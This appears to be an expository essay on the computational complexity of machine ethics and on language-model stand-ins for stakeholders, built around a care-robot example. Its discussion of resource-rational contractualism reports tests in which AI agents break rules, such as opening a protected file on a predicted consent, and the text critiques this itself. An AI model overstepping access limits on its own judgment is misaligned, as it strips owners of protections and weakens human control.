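*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) builds up the machine's problem in stages. It first gives the machine an *oracle*, which reports the moral value of any outcome in a single step, to separate the difficulty of choosing from the difficulty of predicting.

The simplest task is to choose one action. The machine queries the oracle about each action in turn and stores the best one so far. Stenseke's program takes 5*n* + 3 operations for *n* actions, so ten times as many actions take about ten times as long. Scoring each action on several values, or for several stakeholders, only multiplies the work by the number of values or stakeholders, so four actions and three stakeholders need 12 scores.

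The computation grows quickly when a machine can take several actions whose effects interact. Suppose the care robot can turn down the television, repeat the reminder, text the daughter and ask the patient's permission to text her. The reminder may work only if the television is quiet, so the robot can't score each action separately and add the scores. It has to evaluate every combination. With n actions, each either included or left out, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 2ⁿ − 1 if doing nothing is excluded.

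Order can matter too, since texting the daughter before asking for permission is different from asking first. Four actions make 4 one-step plans, 12 two-step plans, 24 three-step plans and 24 four-step plans, or 64 in total.

| Available actions | Choose one | Choose any set | Choose any set in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

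Even at a billion evaluations a second, evaluating every plan counted in the last entry would take about 210 years. Limiting plans to fewer actions greatly reduces the computation. If the robot can take at most two of the 20 actions, there are only 400 ordered plans.

These counts don't depend on whether P equals NP. If every combination could have any value, a machine that skipped one might miss the best. But people's preferences follow patterns, so the values aren't arbitrary, and a designer can use the patterns to write the preferences down compactly. The machine then has to reason with the compact version, which can also be hard.

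### Adding the stakeholders

If an outcome has 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes and about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs to compare. A person who answered 60 comparisons a day, as participants in the kidney studies did, would need about 25 million years to finish, and each stakeholder has a separate set of comparisons to answer.

If the robot only adds up stakeholders' scores, doubling the number of stakeholders only doubles the additions, so the number of people is less of a problem than the number of features. But each person also adds features. If any of ten people might be in the room, there are 1,024 possible groups, and each group may call for different behaviour. The number of outcomes also grows quickly if each person has a machine that can act. Ten machines with four options each can produce 1,048,576 joint outcomes, so a planner searching for the best one faces as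 many possibilities as a planner with 20 yes-or-no features.

### Comparing outcomes in a preference network

A CP-net stores a person's preferences as conditional statements about one feature at a time. A machine can use it to find the person's favourite outcome quickly, unless the dependencies between features form a loop. This is enough if the favourite is available and nobody else objects to it. Otherwise, the machine may have to compare two other outcomes by searching for a chain of single-feature changes between them, which can be much harder.

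Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that this comparison is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, including those with loops. Their proofs build on a closely related type of planning problem. A planner also looks for a sequence of small changes leading from one state to another, and the shortest sequence can be extremely long.

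Loops can also make a network contradict itself. Suppose the patient gives these four statements about a missed dose:

- If the robot tells someone tonight, he prefers his daughter to the nurse.
- If it waits until tomorrow, he prefers the nurse to his daughter.
- If it tells his daughter, he prefers tomorrow to tonight.
- If it tells the nurse, he prefers tonight to tomorrow.

If the robot starts with a plan to tell his daughter tonight, it can improve the outcome by waiting until tomorrow, then by telling the nurse instead, and then by telling the nurse tonight. Switching back to his daughter is another improvement, which returns the robot to its original plan. Four statements are easy to check by hand, but Goldsmith and colleagues show that detecting such contradictions is also PSPACE-complete in general. These results are about the hardest networks, and a patient's real preferences may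 be much simpler.

### Voting on linked issues

A group that has to settle several issues could vote on each one separately. This takes very few votes, but it can produce a package that nobody wants. Suppose the care robot's stakeholders are choosing which measures it should use after a missed dose, and these are their favourite packages:

| | Sound a louder alarm | Text the daughter | Send the nurse |
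|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daughter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Care provider | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each measure passes by two votes to one, so the robot uses all three. But suppose everyone considers this the worst of the eight possible packages, because it would annoy the patient so much that he would unplug the robot. Majority voting can still produce this result because each person's opinion of one measure depends on the other two, and people can't express that when they vote on each measure separately.

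The stakeholders could vote on whole packages instead. Three yes-or-no issues make eight packages, which people can rank, but 20 issues make more than a million. A shorter ballot could let each voter list conditions, such as "text her or send the nurse, but not both". Finding a package that satisfies even one voter's list is NP-hard, because problems like 3-SAT are special cases of it. If voters' conditions conflict, the machine also has to decide whose conditions to break.

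### Finding acceptable arguments

Jiminy, which settles conflicts between stakeholders' norms by argument, looks for *preferred extensions*, the largest sets of arguments that are consistent and counter every attack on them. In the example of the smart home that detected marijuana, one unresolved dispute, over whether to call the police, produced two preferred extensions. Each additional unrelated dispute with two sides doubles the number, so ten disputes would produce 1,024 extensions and 20 would produce 1,048,576.

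The machine may not need to list every preferred extension. It could just check whether an argument for calling the police belongs to at least one. Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres showed in the 1990s that this problem is NP-complete. In 2002, Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved that checking whether an argument belongs to *every* preferred extension is harder still, under standard assumptions. A cautious designer would want the second check, because a conclusion that holds in every extension doesn't depend on which one the machine chooses.

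The grounded extension is much easier to find. The machine accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats this until nothing changes. This takes very little time, but the machine may end up with no advice about the main dispute, as in the smart home.

### Predicting what will happen

Real machines have no oracle, so they also have to estimate the results of their actions. One common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables leading up to a trolley accident, including whether it is a public holiday or raining, how many operators are at work, whether they are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. A machine could use the network to work out how likely a collision is on a holiday, or what difference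 pulling the lever makes.

Eight yes-or-no variables have only 256 combinations. In larger networks, the difficulty depends on how the variables are connected. If they form a chain, each depending only on the one before, the machine can process them in order and discard each one after using it. The number of steps then grows in proportion to *nv*², where *n* is the number of variables and *v* is how many values each can take. For 20 yes-or-no variables, that is about 80. But for networks in general, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to within a guaranteed error.

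Stenseke adds results for machines that can't observe everything that matters, as when the care robot can't see whether the patient swallowed his pill or hid it under his tongue. For such machines, finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If the robot has to consider an unlimited future, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. This result seems less worrying for care robots than for moral theory, because a designer can reasonably have the robot plan only to the end of the week.

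### Checking whether a plan is permissible

A machine could check whether a given plan is acceptable instead of looking for the best one. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel developed a way to do this for several ethical principles. According to *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), they express each principle as a formula that a program can evaluate for a whole plan. How difficult the check is depends on the principle.

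The easiest principle to check forbids any action that is bad in itself. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a three-step plan in which the first action is good and the other two are bad. The program rejects the plan and can give as its reason that the second action is bad. It looks at each action once, so a plan with twice as many steps takes twice as long to check.

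A principle against causing harm requires more work, because the program has to find out what the plan caused. One test is to leave out some of the actions and see whether the harm disappears. Suppose the patient's grandson is asleep in the next room, and the robot's plan is to switch on the lights and sound an alarm, either of which would wake him. He still wakes if only one action is left out, so the program has to try leaving out both. A plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of actions to leave out. Given the right set, the program can quickly confirm that leaving it out prevents the harm, which is typical of problems in NP.

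Under utilitarianism, a plan is permissible only if no other plan would lead to a better outcome, so a machine checking one plan has to rule out a better outcome from every other. In the standard planning language, this check is PSPACE-complete, so judging a plan can be as hard as making one. Rules about actions are easier to check, which gives designers a practical reason to prefer them. But this is no evidence that the rules are right, since a plan can cause harm even if each of its actions is innocent.

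### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

After surveying problems from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". By "perfect" he means machines that always find the best answer by the standards of their theory. If P ≠ NP, his conclusion seems right, but only in the sense that no machine can find the best answer to every problem in a reasonable time.

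Complexity classes describe the hardest cases of a problem, which may be rare. Stenseke acknowledges that an intractable method is harmless if the problem always stays small, and that many NP-hard problems have algorithms whose running time grows very quickly with only one part of the input. If that part is the number of actions that interact, the algorithm could still be practical for a care robot that might have hundreds of facts to consider but only five such actions.

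Experience with logic problems supports this optimism. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle large practical instances of a problem that is NP-complete in general. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis will never beat the method these solvers already use, and says "we are running out of examples" of real-world problems that would require P = NP. Several leading programs for finding preferred extensions translate the arguments into logic and pass them to a SAT solver.

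A problem can have many options and still be easy to solve. Software that assigns ten injured people to five hospitals after an accident has 9,765,625 possible assignments. But if each patient's chances depend only on their own hospital, and each hospital has a fixed number of beds, a standard method finds the assignment with the highest total of those chances without trying them all. The problem can become intractable when patients affect each other's chances, for example by needing the same surgical team at the same time. The situations with the most interactions may also be the ones with the most at stake.

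Somebody could also create hard cases on purpose. A company's stand-in could submit hundreds of entangled arguments so that the machine runs out of time and follows its default program. A limit on the number of arguments would prevent this, but it could also exclude a stakeholder with a complicated case.

People face the same limits. A nurse with ten possible actions doesn't compare 9,864,100 plans, and nobody blames her. That perfect moral machines are impossible is therefore a poor argument for leaving decisions to people. Stenseke also uses complexity to study human morality, partly because it can show which problems a follower of a given theory could reasonably be expected to solve. He also notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick treated utilitarianism as a standard for judging decisions, not as a strict procedure for making them. A machine could accept the same standard and use a simpler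 method day to day.

Many people would also say that ethics demands only a permissible action, not the best one. Stenseke replies that somebody then has to justify the threshold for permissibility. If the best option has a moral value of 100 and the machine can only find one worth 50, it isn't obvious that 50 is enough. This is a fair point, but designers already have to set a similar threshold when they decide how much norm-breaking to tolerate. Stakeholders could set minimum standards, such as the patient never missing two doses in a row and nobody waking the daughter for anything less serious. A machine can quickly check a proposed plan against these standards. Finding a plan that meets them all can still be NP-hard, but in an easy case the machine may find one almost immediately and can then stop searching.

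### Simpler preferences

Designers have several ways to make the computation manageable, but each has a drawback. The most drastic is to assume that preferences are *separable*, meaning that a person's opinion of one feature never depends on the others. The robot can then choose each of the 20 features separately instead of comparing a million outcomes. However, it can't represent the preferences of a patient who would accept either a text to his daughter or a visit from the nurse, but not both.

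A less drastic assumption is that each feature is directly linked to only a few others. Suppose the patient's scores link the person the robot tells to the time, and the time to the method. For each time, the robot finds the better method. For each person, it then finds the better time, including the score of the method picked for that time. Finally, it compares the people. A chain of 20 yes-or-no features has 19 links with four scores each, so 76 scores are enough to find the best of 1,048,576 outcomes. Similar methods work for tree-shaped preferences. In a tree-shaped CP-net with yes-or-no features, the time needed to compare two outcomes grows only with the square of the number of features.

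When the robot combines several people's preferences, the result can be complicated even if each person's preferences are simple. Suppose the patient links "whom" with "when", his daughter links "when" with "how", and the care provider links "how" with "whom". Each person has only one link, but together the links form a loop in the total score. Three features are still easy to handle, but a large group could link nearly every feature with every other.

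The simpler structure may also be wrong. Stenseke notes that the conditions that make calculation tractable in a Bayesian network may not hold in reality. If the patient's feelings about the nurse depend on who else is visiting, a robot whose network omits that link can quickly choose the wrong option with high confidence.

### Rules worked out in advance

A designer can also do most of the computing before the machine needs the answer. The voting system for self-driving cars, for example, averaged the voters' models beforehand.

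The most complete version is a table with an action for every situation. For 20 yes-or-no facts, a table with one byte per situation takes up only about a megabyte, but for 40 facts it takes up about a terabyte. Someone also has to work out every entry, so the table moves the computation earlier without reducing it. This is still useful because a designer may have months to work out a decision that a car may have to make in a fraction of a second.

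General rules are much shorter than tables. "Don't phone the daughter between eleven and seven" covers every night-time situation, but it applies equally to a missed vitamin and a missed heart pill. Adding exceptions makes the rule more accurate but gradually turns it back into a table. Rules worked out in advance also reflect the stakeholders' preferences at that time, so the robot may keep following the daughter's old wishes after she has changed her mind.

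### Approximation

An *approximation algorithm* guarantees a result within some distance of the best one. A well-known example chooses actions one at a time, always adding the one that improves the total most. If adding an action never does harm, and helps less the more actions the machine has already chosen, the result is worth at least 63% of the best set of the same size. The care robot's actions meet neither condition, because another reminder can do harm and turning down the television makes a reminder more useful.

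Even a guarantee that the machine's plan will have a total score close to the best possible may not protect each stakeholder. If the best plan scores 100 and the machine finds one that scores 95, the patient could bear the entire five-point loss. A designer who cares about the worst-off person therefore needs a separate guarantee for them.

Machines often approximate probabilities by running many random simulations. This works best when no important probability is close to 0 or 1. Stenseke cites an algorithm that can approximate inferences in a Bayesian network in tractable time if there are no such extremes. But disasters are usually unlikely. If a robot's plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an overdose, 1,000 simulations will miss the overdose about 90% of the time, and the robot would then treat the plan as safe. A designer can simulate dangerous events more often than they really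 happen and correct for this afterwards, but only if someone has already thought of those events.

Asking a language model for a verdict skips the search, but does not guarantee how close the answer is to the best one.

### Deciding one issue at a time

A group can avoid voting on every package by settling issues in order and announcing each result before the next vote. Twenty issues then need 20 votes. In the earlier example, suppose the stakeholders vote on the alarm, then the text, then the nurse, and each votes according to their favourite package on the first two. The alarm and the text both pass. Everyone then knows that sending the nurse as well would produce the package they all rank last, so they all vote against sending the nurse.

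This avoids the disaster but produces the patient's favourite package. If the vote on the alarm comes last, the group rejects the alarm and the daughter gets her favourite, while the care provider gets its favourite if the vote on the text comes last. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner. The stakeholders could also vote differently once they realised this. For example, the daughter might oppose the text in the second vote to keep the nurse's visit possible.

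The method works better when the issues can be ordered so that people's opinions on each one depend only on those before it. For example, the group might decide whom to tell about a missed dose before deciding when and how to tell them. Such an order isn't always possible, because one stakeholder may need to know when before choosing how, while another may need to know how before choosing when. A random order would stop anyone from fixing the result in advance, but it would leave the robot's behaviour partly to chance.

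### What the scalability tests vary

Stenseke noted in 2023 that machine ethics had no general benchmarks for comparing systems, so researchers could evaluate each system only under the conditions of its own experiment. Most published tests of the designs covered earlier increase one quantity and keep the others fixed.

| Test | What the researchers varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Loreggia and colleagues, distance between CP-nets | Features, from two to nine | Only two or three networks at a time |
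| Noothigattu and colleagues, voting for self-driving cars | Outcomes per dilemma, from two to ten | 23 features and a single choice |
| Ajmeri and colleagues, Elessar | How cautious users were about privacy | 580 agents and eight places |
| Memon and colleagues, RobEthiChor | Facts about each user, up to 100 | Two parties who want the same thing |

The clearest example is the CP-net test, where computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds for nine features, which make 130,816 pairs of outcomes. If the time per pair stayed the same, 20 features would take more than four years. It could take longer, because each pair gets harder to compare as the network grows. The proposed approximations are much faster, but nobody can check their accuracy at 20 features without the exact distance.

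RobEthiChor's timings are a poor guide to this kind of growth because its robots never had to compare combinations of actions. Elessar's simulation had many more agents, but it varied their attitudes, not the size of the problem.

A more informative test would increase the number of interacting actions and stakeholders together. Researchers could start with problems small enough to solve exactly, and record how often a faster method chooses a different option from the exact solution and which stakeholder is worse off as a result. They could then see whether the errors grow with problem size and whether they repeatedly harm the same stakeholder.

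## Language models as stand-ins for stakeholders

Most designs described so far need someone to write down stakeholders' preferences or norms in a form a program can use in calculations. In a newer approach, the designer describes each stakeholder in ordinary English and tells a language model to speak for that person. Several of these stand-ins discuss the decision, and then a fixed rule or another language model chooses.

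Using language models as stand-ins for stakeholders removes much of the work of writing norms by hand. Jiminy, which settles conflicts by argument, ignores any situation that no norm mentions, such as a teenager who is unusually slow to wake up. A language model is trained on many descriptions of illness and family life, so one standing in for the teenager's parents might raise the possibility of an overdose without a rule about it. The models also give their reasons in plain language, which a parent can read and dispute without knowing formal logic.

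Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, tried the approach on a simulated power grid. One program's objective was to save money by running diesel generators and draining batteries, while another's was to keep both in reserve for emergencies. Each program had its own language-model agent to negotiate for it, so engineers didn't have to write a rule for every possible conflict, and neither program had to reveal its objective. In 20 trials, the researchers compared direct negotiation, a mediator that was also a language model, and a fixed formula. The average outcomes were similar, with very little diesel use and modest battery use.

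The stakeholders here were programs, though, and each agent could consult an exact formula for its program's preferences. A designer who writes a paragraph about a patient's daughter so that a language model can stand in for her has nothing comparable to check the model against.

### From a role description to a decision

For the care robot, the process could work like this:

1. The designer writes a role description for each stakeholder. The daughter's might tell the model that she wants to hear about missed doses quickly but respects her father's independence.
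2. Each stand-in proposes what the robot should do and explains why.
3. Each stand-in reads the other proposals, objects to anything its stakeholder would dislike, and may revise its own.
4. Each stand-in ranks all the proposals that remain.
5. A voting rule, or another language model, turns the rankings into a choice.

Suppose the stand-ins end up with the robot's four usual options and rank them in the order of the stakeholders' original scores. A Borda count, which gives three points for first place down to none for last, would then put telling the daughter first with 6 points, ahead of calling the nurse (5), reminding the patient again (4) and waiting (3).

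Discussion among stand-ins can distort the result before they vote. Forster and colleagues, who propose stand-ins for travel recommendations, warn that groups of language-model agents can favour the agent that speaks first and that articulate agents can dominate. Their framework hides each agent's instructions from the others and combines the agents' lists using voting rules. They also cite a comparison in which a mediating model could favour marginalised groups, whereas voting tended to raise overall utility.

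### Lark

*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a loop that imitates evolution. A language model writes a set of proposals and makes small improvements to some of them. Simulated stakeholders then rank the proposals. The program scores each proposal using a Borda count weighted by each stakeholder's influence, and lowers the score if the proposal is too long. It then copies some of the high-scoring proposals, adapts each copy to a particular group or objective, and keeps the best proposals for the next round.

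The researchers tested Lark on 30 invented scenarios, including clinical decisions and where to build infrastructure. A language model graded the plans out of 50 for completeness, feasibility, detail, respect for constraints and clarity. After five rounds, Lark's plans averaged 29.4, compared with 23.7 for the underlying model alone, but Lark cost about eight times as much. Replacing the Borda count with simple averaging lowered Lark's score by 2.4 points.

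OpenAI's o3 model scored 28.8 without the loop, which was not a statistically significant difference from Lark's score. A stronger model working alone therefore did about as well as a weaker one with a panel of simulated stakeholders. No real stakeholders took part, and the grades measured the quality of the written plan rather than whether the people it affects would accept it.

Copying proposals can also change the winner of a Borda count. In the care example, telling the daughter beat calling the nurse by 6 points to 5. Suppose the program adds two variants of the nurse proposal, and every stand-in ranks them just below the original. Calling the nurse now wins by 11 points to 10, although no stand-in has changed its ranking of the two original proposals. The penalty for length can also change the winner. If the proposal to tell the daughter lost 20% of its original 6 points for being wordy,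 it would drop to 4.8 and lose to calling the nurse.

### Losing the role

A stand-in is useful only if it keeps expressing its stakeholder's priorities. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested this by having a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, play three stand-ins at a hospital outpatient clinic, one each for the patients, the doctor and the scheduling staff. Each stand-in rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9.

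The stand-ins then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's ratings, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. For comparison, a formula with no language model moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group's average in every round.

The researchers tested each role under four conditions, such as a clinic with long waits or one running late. They then checked whether each stand-in still gave its own main concern more weight than the other two did, as the patients' stand-in should for waiting time. This gave 12 checks for each method:

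| | Priority kept | Unclear | Priority reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging reasons | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging got a perfect result because moving everyone towards the same average always keeps their ratings in the same order, but it also shrank the differences to about 27% of their original size. The results for discussion are more worrying, because most of the original priorities became unclear or reversed even though the researchers had told the stand-ins to stay faithful to their roles and not to move merely to create consensus.

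The stand-ins didn't always agree more after losing their roles, and in the clinic that was running late, their disagreement roughly doubled. They also became less responsive to the facts. Before the discussion, they rated overtime about 2.5 points higher in that clinic than in an ordinary one. Afterwards, the difference was 1.0 point if they had exchanged numbers and 1.3 if they had exchanged reasons.

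This changed the decisions. Boresta and colleagues used the average ratings to choose a schedule for seven patients. With the ratings the stand-ins gave for an ordinary clinic before discussion, the best schedule made patients wait 86 minutes in total, with no idle time or overtime for the doctor. After either kind of discussion, the best schedule had 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Averaging left the original choice unchanged. Nothing about the clinic had changed to justify the switch, though patients might well prefer the shorter wait.

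Other studies that Boresta and colleagues cite found similar problems. In simulated political debates, role-playing agents drifted towards the model's default positions, and in another set of debates, groups of agents converged more strongly than groups of people. Simulations often use one model for every role, which probably makes these problems worse because all the stand-ins share the same defaults. If stand-ins for a father and daughter quickly agree about a phone call, their agreement may reflect the model's defaults more than the family's views.

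### Sensitivity to order and wording

In a second experiment, the same researchers had stand-ins choose between two ways of running an emergency department. One option had shorter waits, and the other kept a minor injuries unit open for fewer hours. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, picked the option listed first in 86% to 90% of comparisons, depending on its role. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same option both times for only 19% to 26% of pairs. Qwen3.5-27B was more consistent, choosing the same option both times for 29% to 61% of pairs.

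These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may keep to their roles better. The study also had no human participants, so it shows that the stand-ins were inconsistent, but not how closely they matched real patients and doctors. Still, a designer could easily test any model by swapping the order of the options before relying on its rankings.

The role description can also outweigh what the designer says about a stakeholder's interests. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four models played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each player had two options, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs made the most polluting outcome a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no player could gain by changing only their own action.

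When the players had role descriptions, the models almost never reached that outcome, even with a complete table of payoffs. With the table but no role descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did.

Ignoring payoffs can be realistic. The polluting outcome requires the activist not to campaign, and a real activist might campaign even if it left them worse off. The models without roles also didn't simply follow the payoffs. In the 41 scenarios where the clean outcome was an equilibrium, Qwen2.5-32B without roles reached it in 96% of runs when it wasn't given the payoffs, but in only 17% when it was.

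Small choices in a prompt can have large effects. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the role descriptions with the payoffs unchanged. The results averaged more than two different outcomes per scenario, and some scenarios produced five. If the care robot's designer describes "a worried daughter" and adds that she doesn't mind missed vitamins, the stand-in might still insist on hearing about every pill. Rewording the description could unintentionally change the robot's decision.

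### Human-looking compromises

Even when stand-ins compromise about as much as people do, they may do so differently. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B with 764 people in a foraging game. Players chose among nine locations, where a higher reward came with a greater risk that a predator would catch them. They played alone, then in pairs. Each pair foraged halfway between the two partners' choices and shared the result equally.

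Both people and agents moved towards their partners, but the distance between partners affected people's adjustments about five times as strongly as it affected the agents'. People also responded to their partner's previous move, while the agents showed no detectable response to it. The bolder partner moved further towards the other among people, whereas the more cautious partner did so among agents.

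If that pattern carried over to other decisions, a cautious stakeholder could lose out just because a language model spoke for her. The study gives only weak evidence of this, since it used one model and a game about risk that involved no conflict between ethical views. It does show that a reasonable-looking compromise is not necessarily one the people themselves would have reached.

The players also divided credit and blame after each round. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests tended to be less self-serving in these judgments. For the agents, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. Okada and colleagues therefore warn against relying on agents' own reports to oversee them.

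The hospital study raises a similar doubt about the reasons stand-ins give each other. In the later rounds, 96% of valid responses cited another stand-in's argument. But when the researchers lengthened patients' waiting time, only 9% of valid responses listed waiting time among the facts used. Readable reasons still help people find mistakes, such as a claim that a patient missed a dose he had taken, but they are much less reliable as a record of why the model made its choice.

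### Resource-rational contractualism

Using stand-ins also requires a standard for what counts as a good decision. *Contractualism* is the view that people should act on principles that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Getting everyone together is usually impractical, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement and put more effort into the approximation when the benefit justifies it.

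They describe a range of methods. The most demanding is to have the actual people negotiate. A less demanding one is *virtual bargaining*, in which the system simulates what those people would agree to. The least demanding is to apply a rule derived from earlier agreements.

One way to formalise the choice is to measure mutual benefit by multiplying together everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. The system then picks the method *m* with the highest expected value of

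*Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)*

where *xₘ* is the arrangement the method produces, *Δuᵢ* is person *i*'s gain and *C* is the cost of using the method. Suppose a rule would produce a benefit of 6 at a cost of 1, and virtual bargaining would produce 8 at a cost of 4. The rule is better, by 5 to 4. If the benefits were ten times as large, bargaining would be better, by 76 to 59.

A strong argument for this approach is that it helps a system detect when a rule no longer serves its purpose. In one of the paper's examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party. A system that treats the ban as an approximation of what neighbours would accept can allow the party. Similarly, a care robot with a rule against phoning the daughter at night could phone her if it had information that she was awake on a night shift.

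Levine and colleagues tested four prompts on four models, using 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. For example, the agent might need to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't reach. In half the cases, breaking the rule did little harm and benefited everyone. In the rest, it did more harm for a smaller benefit to one party. Models that followed rules used little computation but were often wrong when breaking the rule would have benefited everyone. Virtual bargaining was almost always right but used the most computation. A prompt that let the model choose between the two methods fell in between, and it helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

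However, the researchers decided which answers were right by asking what would be mutually beneficial, and in the bargaining prompt they told the model to look for exactly that. The test therefore shows that models can follow the method, but not that the method gives morally correct answers. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of moral trade-offs and more representative cases.

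Their prompt for choosing a method also leads the model to skip bargaining in some cases that need it. The model is instructed to bargain only if the case is unusual *and* the stakes are at least moderate, and otherwise to apply a rule. A missed heart pill may be routine for a care robot, so the model would apply a rule despite the danger. The model also has to judge whether a case is unusual before thinking carefully about it.

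The formula also has a weakness, which is that someone who uses bigger numbers would get more careful treatment. When a system only compares products of gains, doubling one person's scores doesn't change which arrangement is best, but it can when the system also subtracts a cost. In the example above, doubling one person's scores raises the benefits to 12 and 16, so bargaining now beats the rule by 12 to 11.

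A more basic problem is that there may be no mutually beneficial agreement to approximate. In the care robot's table, whichever of the four options the robot would take without an agreement, switching to any other would leave someone worse off. The stakeholders might still agree on a plan for several evenings, or on a way to avoid an outcome they all dislike, such as the patient unplugging the robot. But the method gives little guidance for choosing among the four options on a single evening.

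Simulated consent also differs from actual consent. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract binds nobody, because nobody made it. This objection matters more when a machine simulates the consent. If an agent opens a protected file because it wrongly predicts that the owner would agree, the owner loses the protection that the rule gave him. Virtual bargaining is easier to defend when the action is reversible and the agent tells the person afterwards.

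Contractualist research also suggests limits on what a stand-in may argue. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, proposes modeling virtual bargaining as an exchange of arguments. An objection has to concern a principle's effect on particular people, so the care provider's stand-in could not defend calling the nurse by pointing to a greater total benefit. This protects individuals from the majority, though a program still has to compare one person's objection with another's.

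### Considering only a few options

Suppose three stand-ins discuss how to respond to a missed dose, and each proposes two plans. They have only six plans to rank, but 20 optional measures can be combined in more than a million ways, and the best combination may be one that none of them proposed. Deliberation hides this problem more than it solves it, because the model relies on what it has learned to guess which few plans are worth discussing.

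That may be good enough, since people do the same and often choose well. But a reader of the discussion can't see a better plan if nobody mentioned it. Lark searches a little further by repeatedly copying and editing plans, but it starts from the model's own proposals and isn't guaranteed to find the best plan.

Simulating a discussion among many stakeholders is easier than working out how a plan would affect them all over time. If every stand-in answers every other one in each round, three stand-ins produce 6 replies per round, ten produce 90 and fifty produce 2,450. This could be expensive and slow, but the number of replies grows only roughly with the square of the number of stand-ins. *Bounded Morality* (2026) describes contractualist reasoning as tracing consequences in depth for a limited set of people, which suits small-scale decisions with high stakes. That describes a disagreement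 between a father and daughter, but not a hospital's budget, which affects many patients. If a designer shortened the list of patients to make the discussion manageable, they would be deciding whose objections the system could take into account.

Some systems combine language models with conventional optimisation. In the clinic study, the stand-ins supplied only the weights, and an optimisation program found the best of 120 possible schedules. On the power grid, each agent decided how far to move towards a compromise, and a solver found the settings that served its program best within that limit. Optimisation makes the search much more reliable, but the result still depends on the weights or concessions the language models supply. Someone also has to describe the options and their effects in a form the solver can use, which brings back some of the work that language models were supposed to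 remove.
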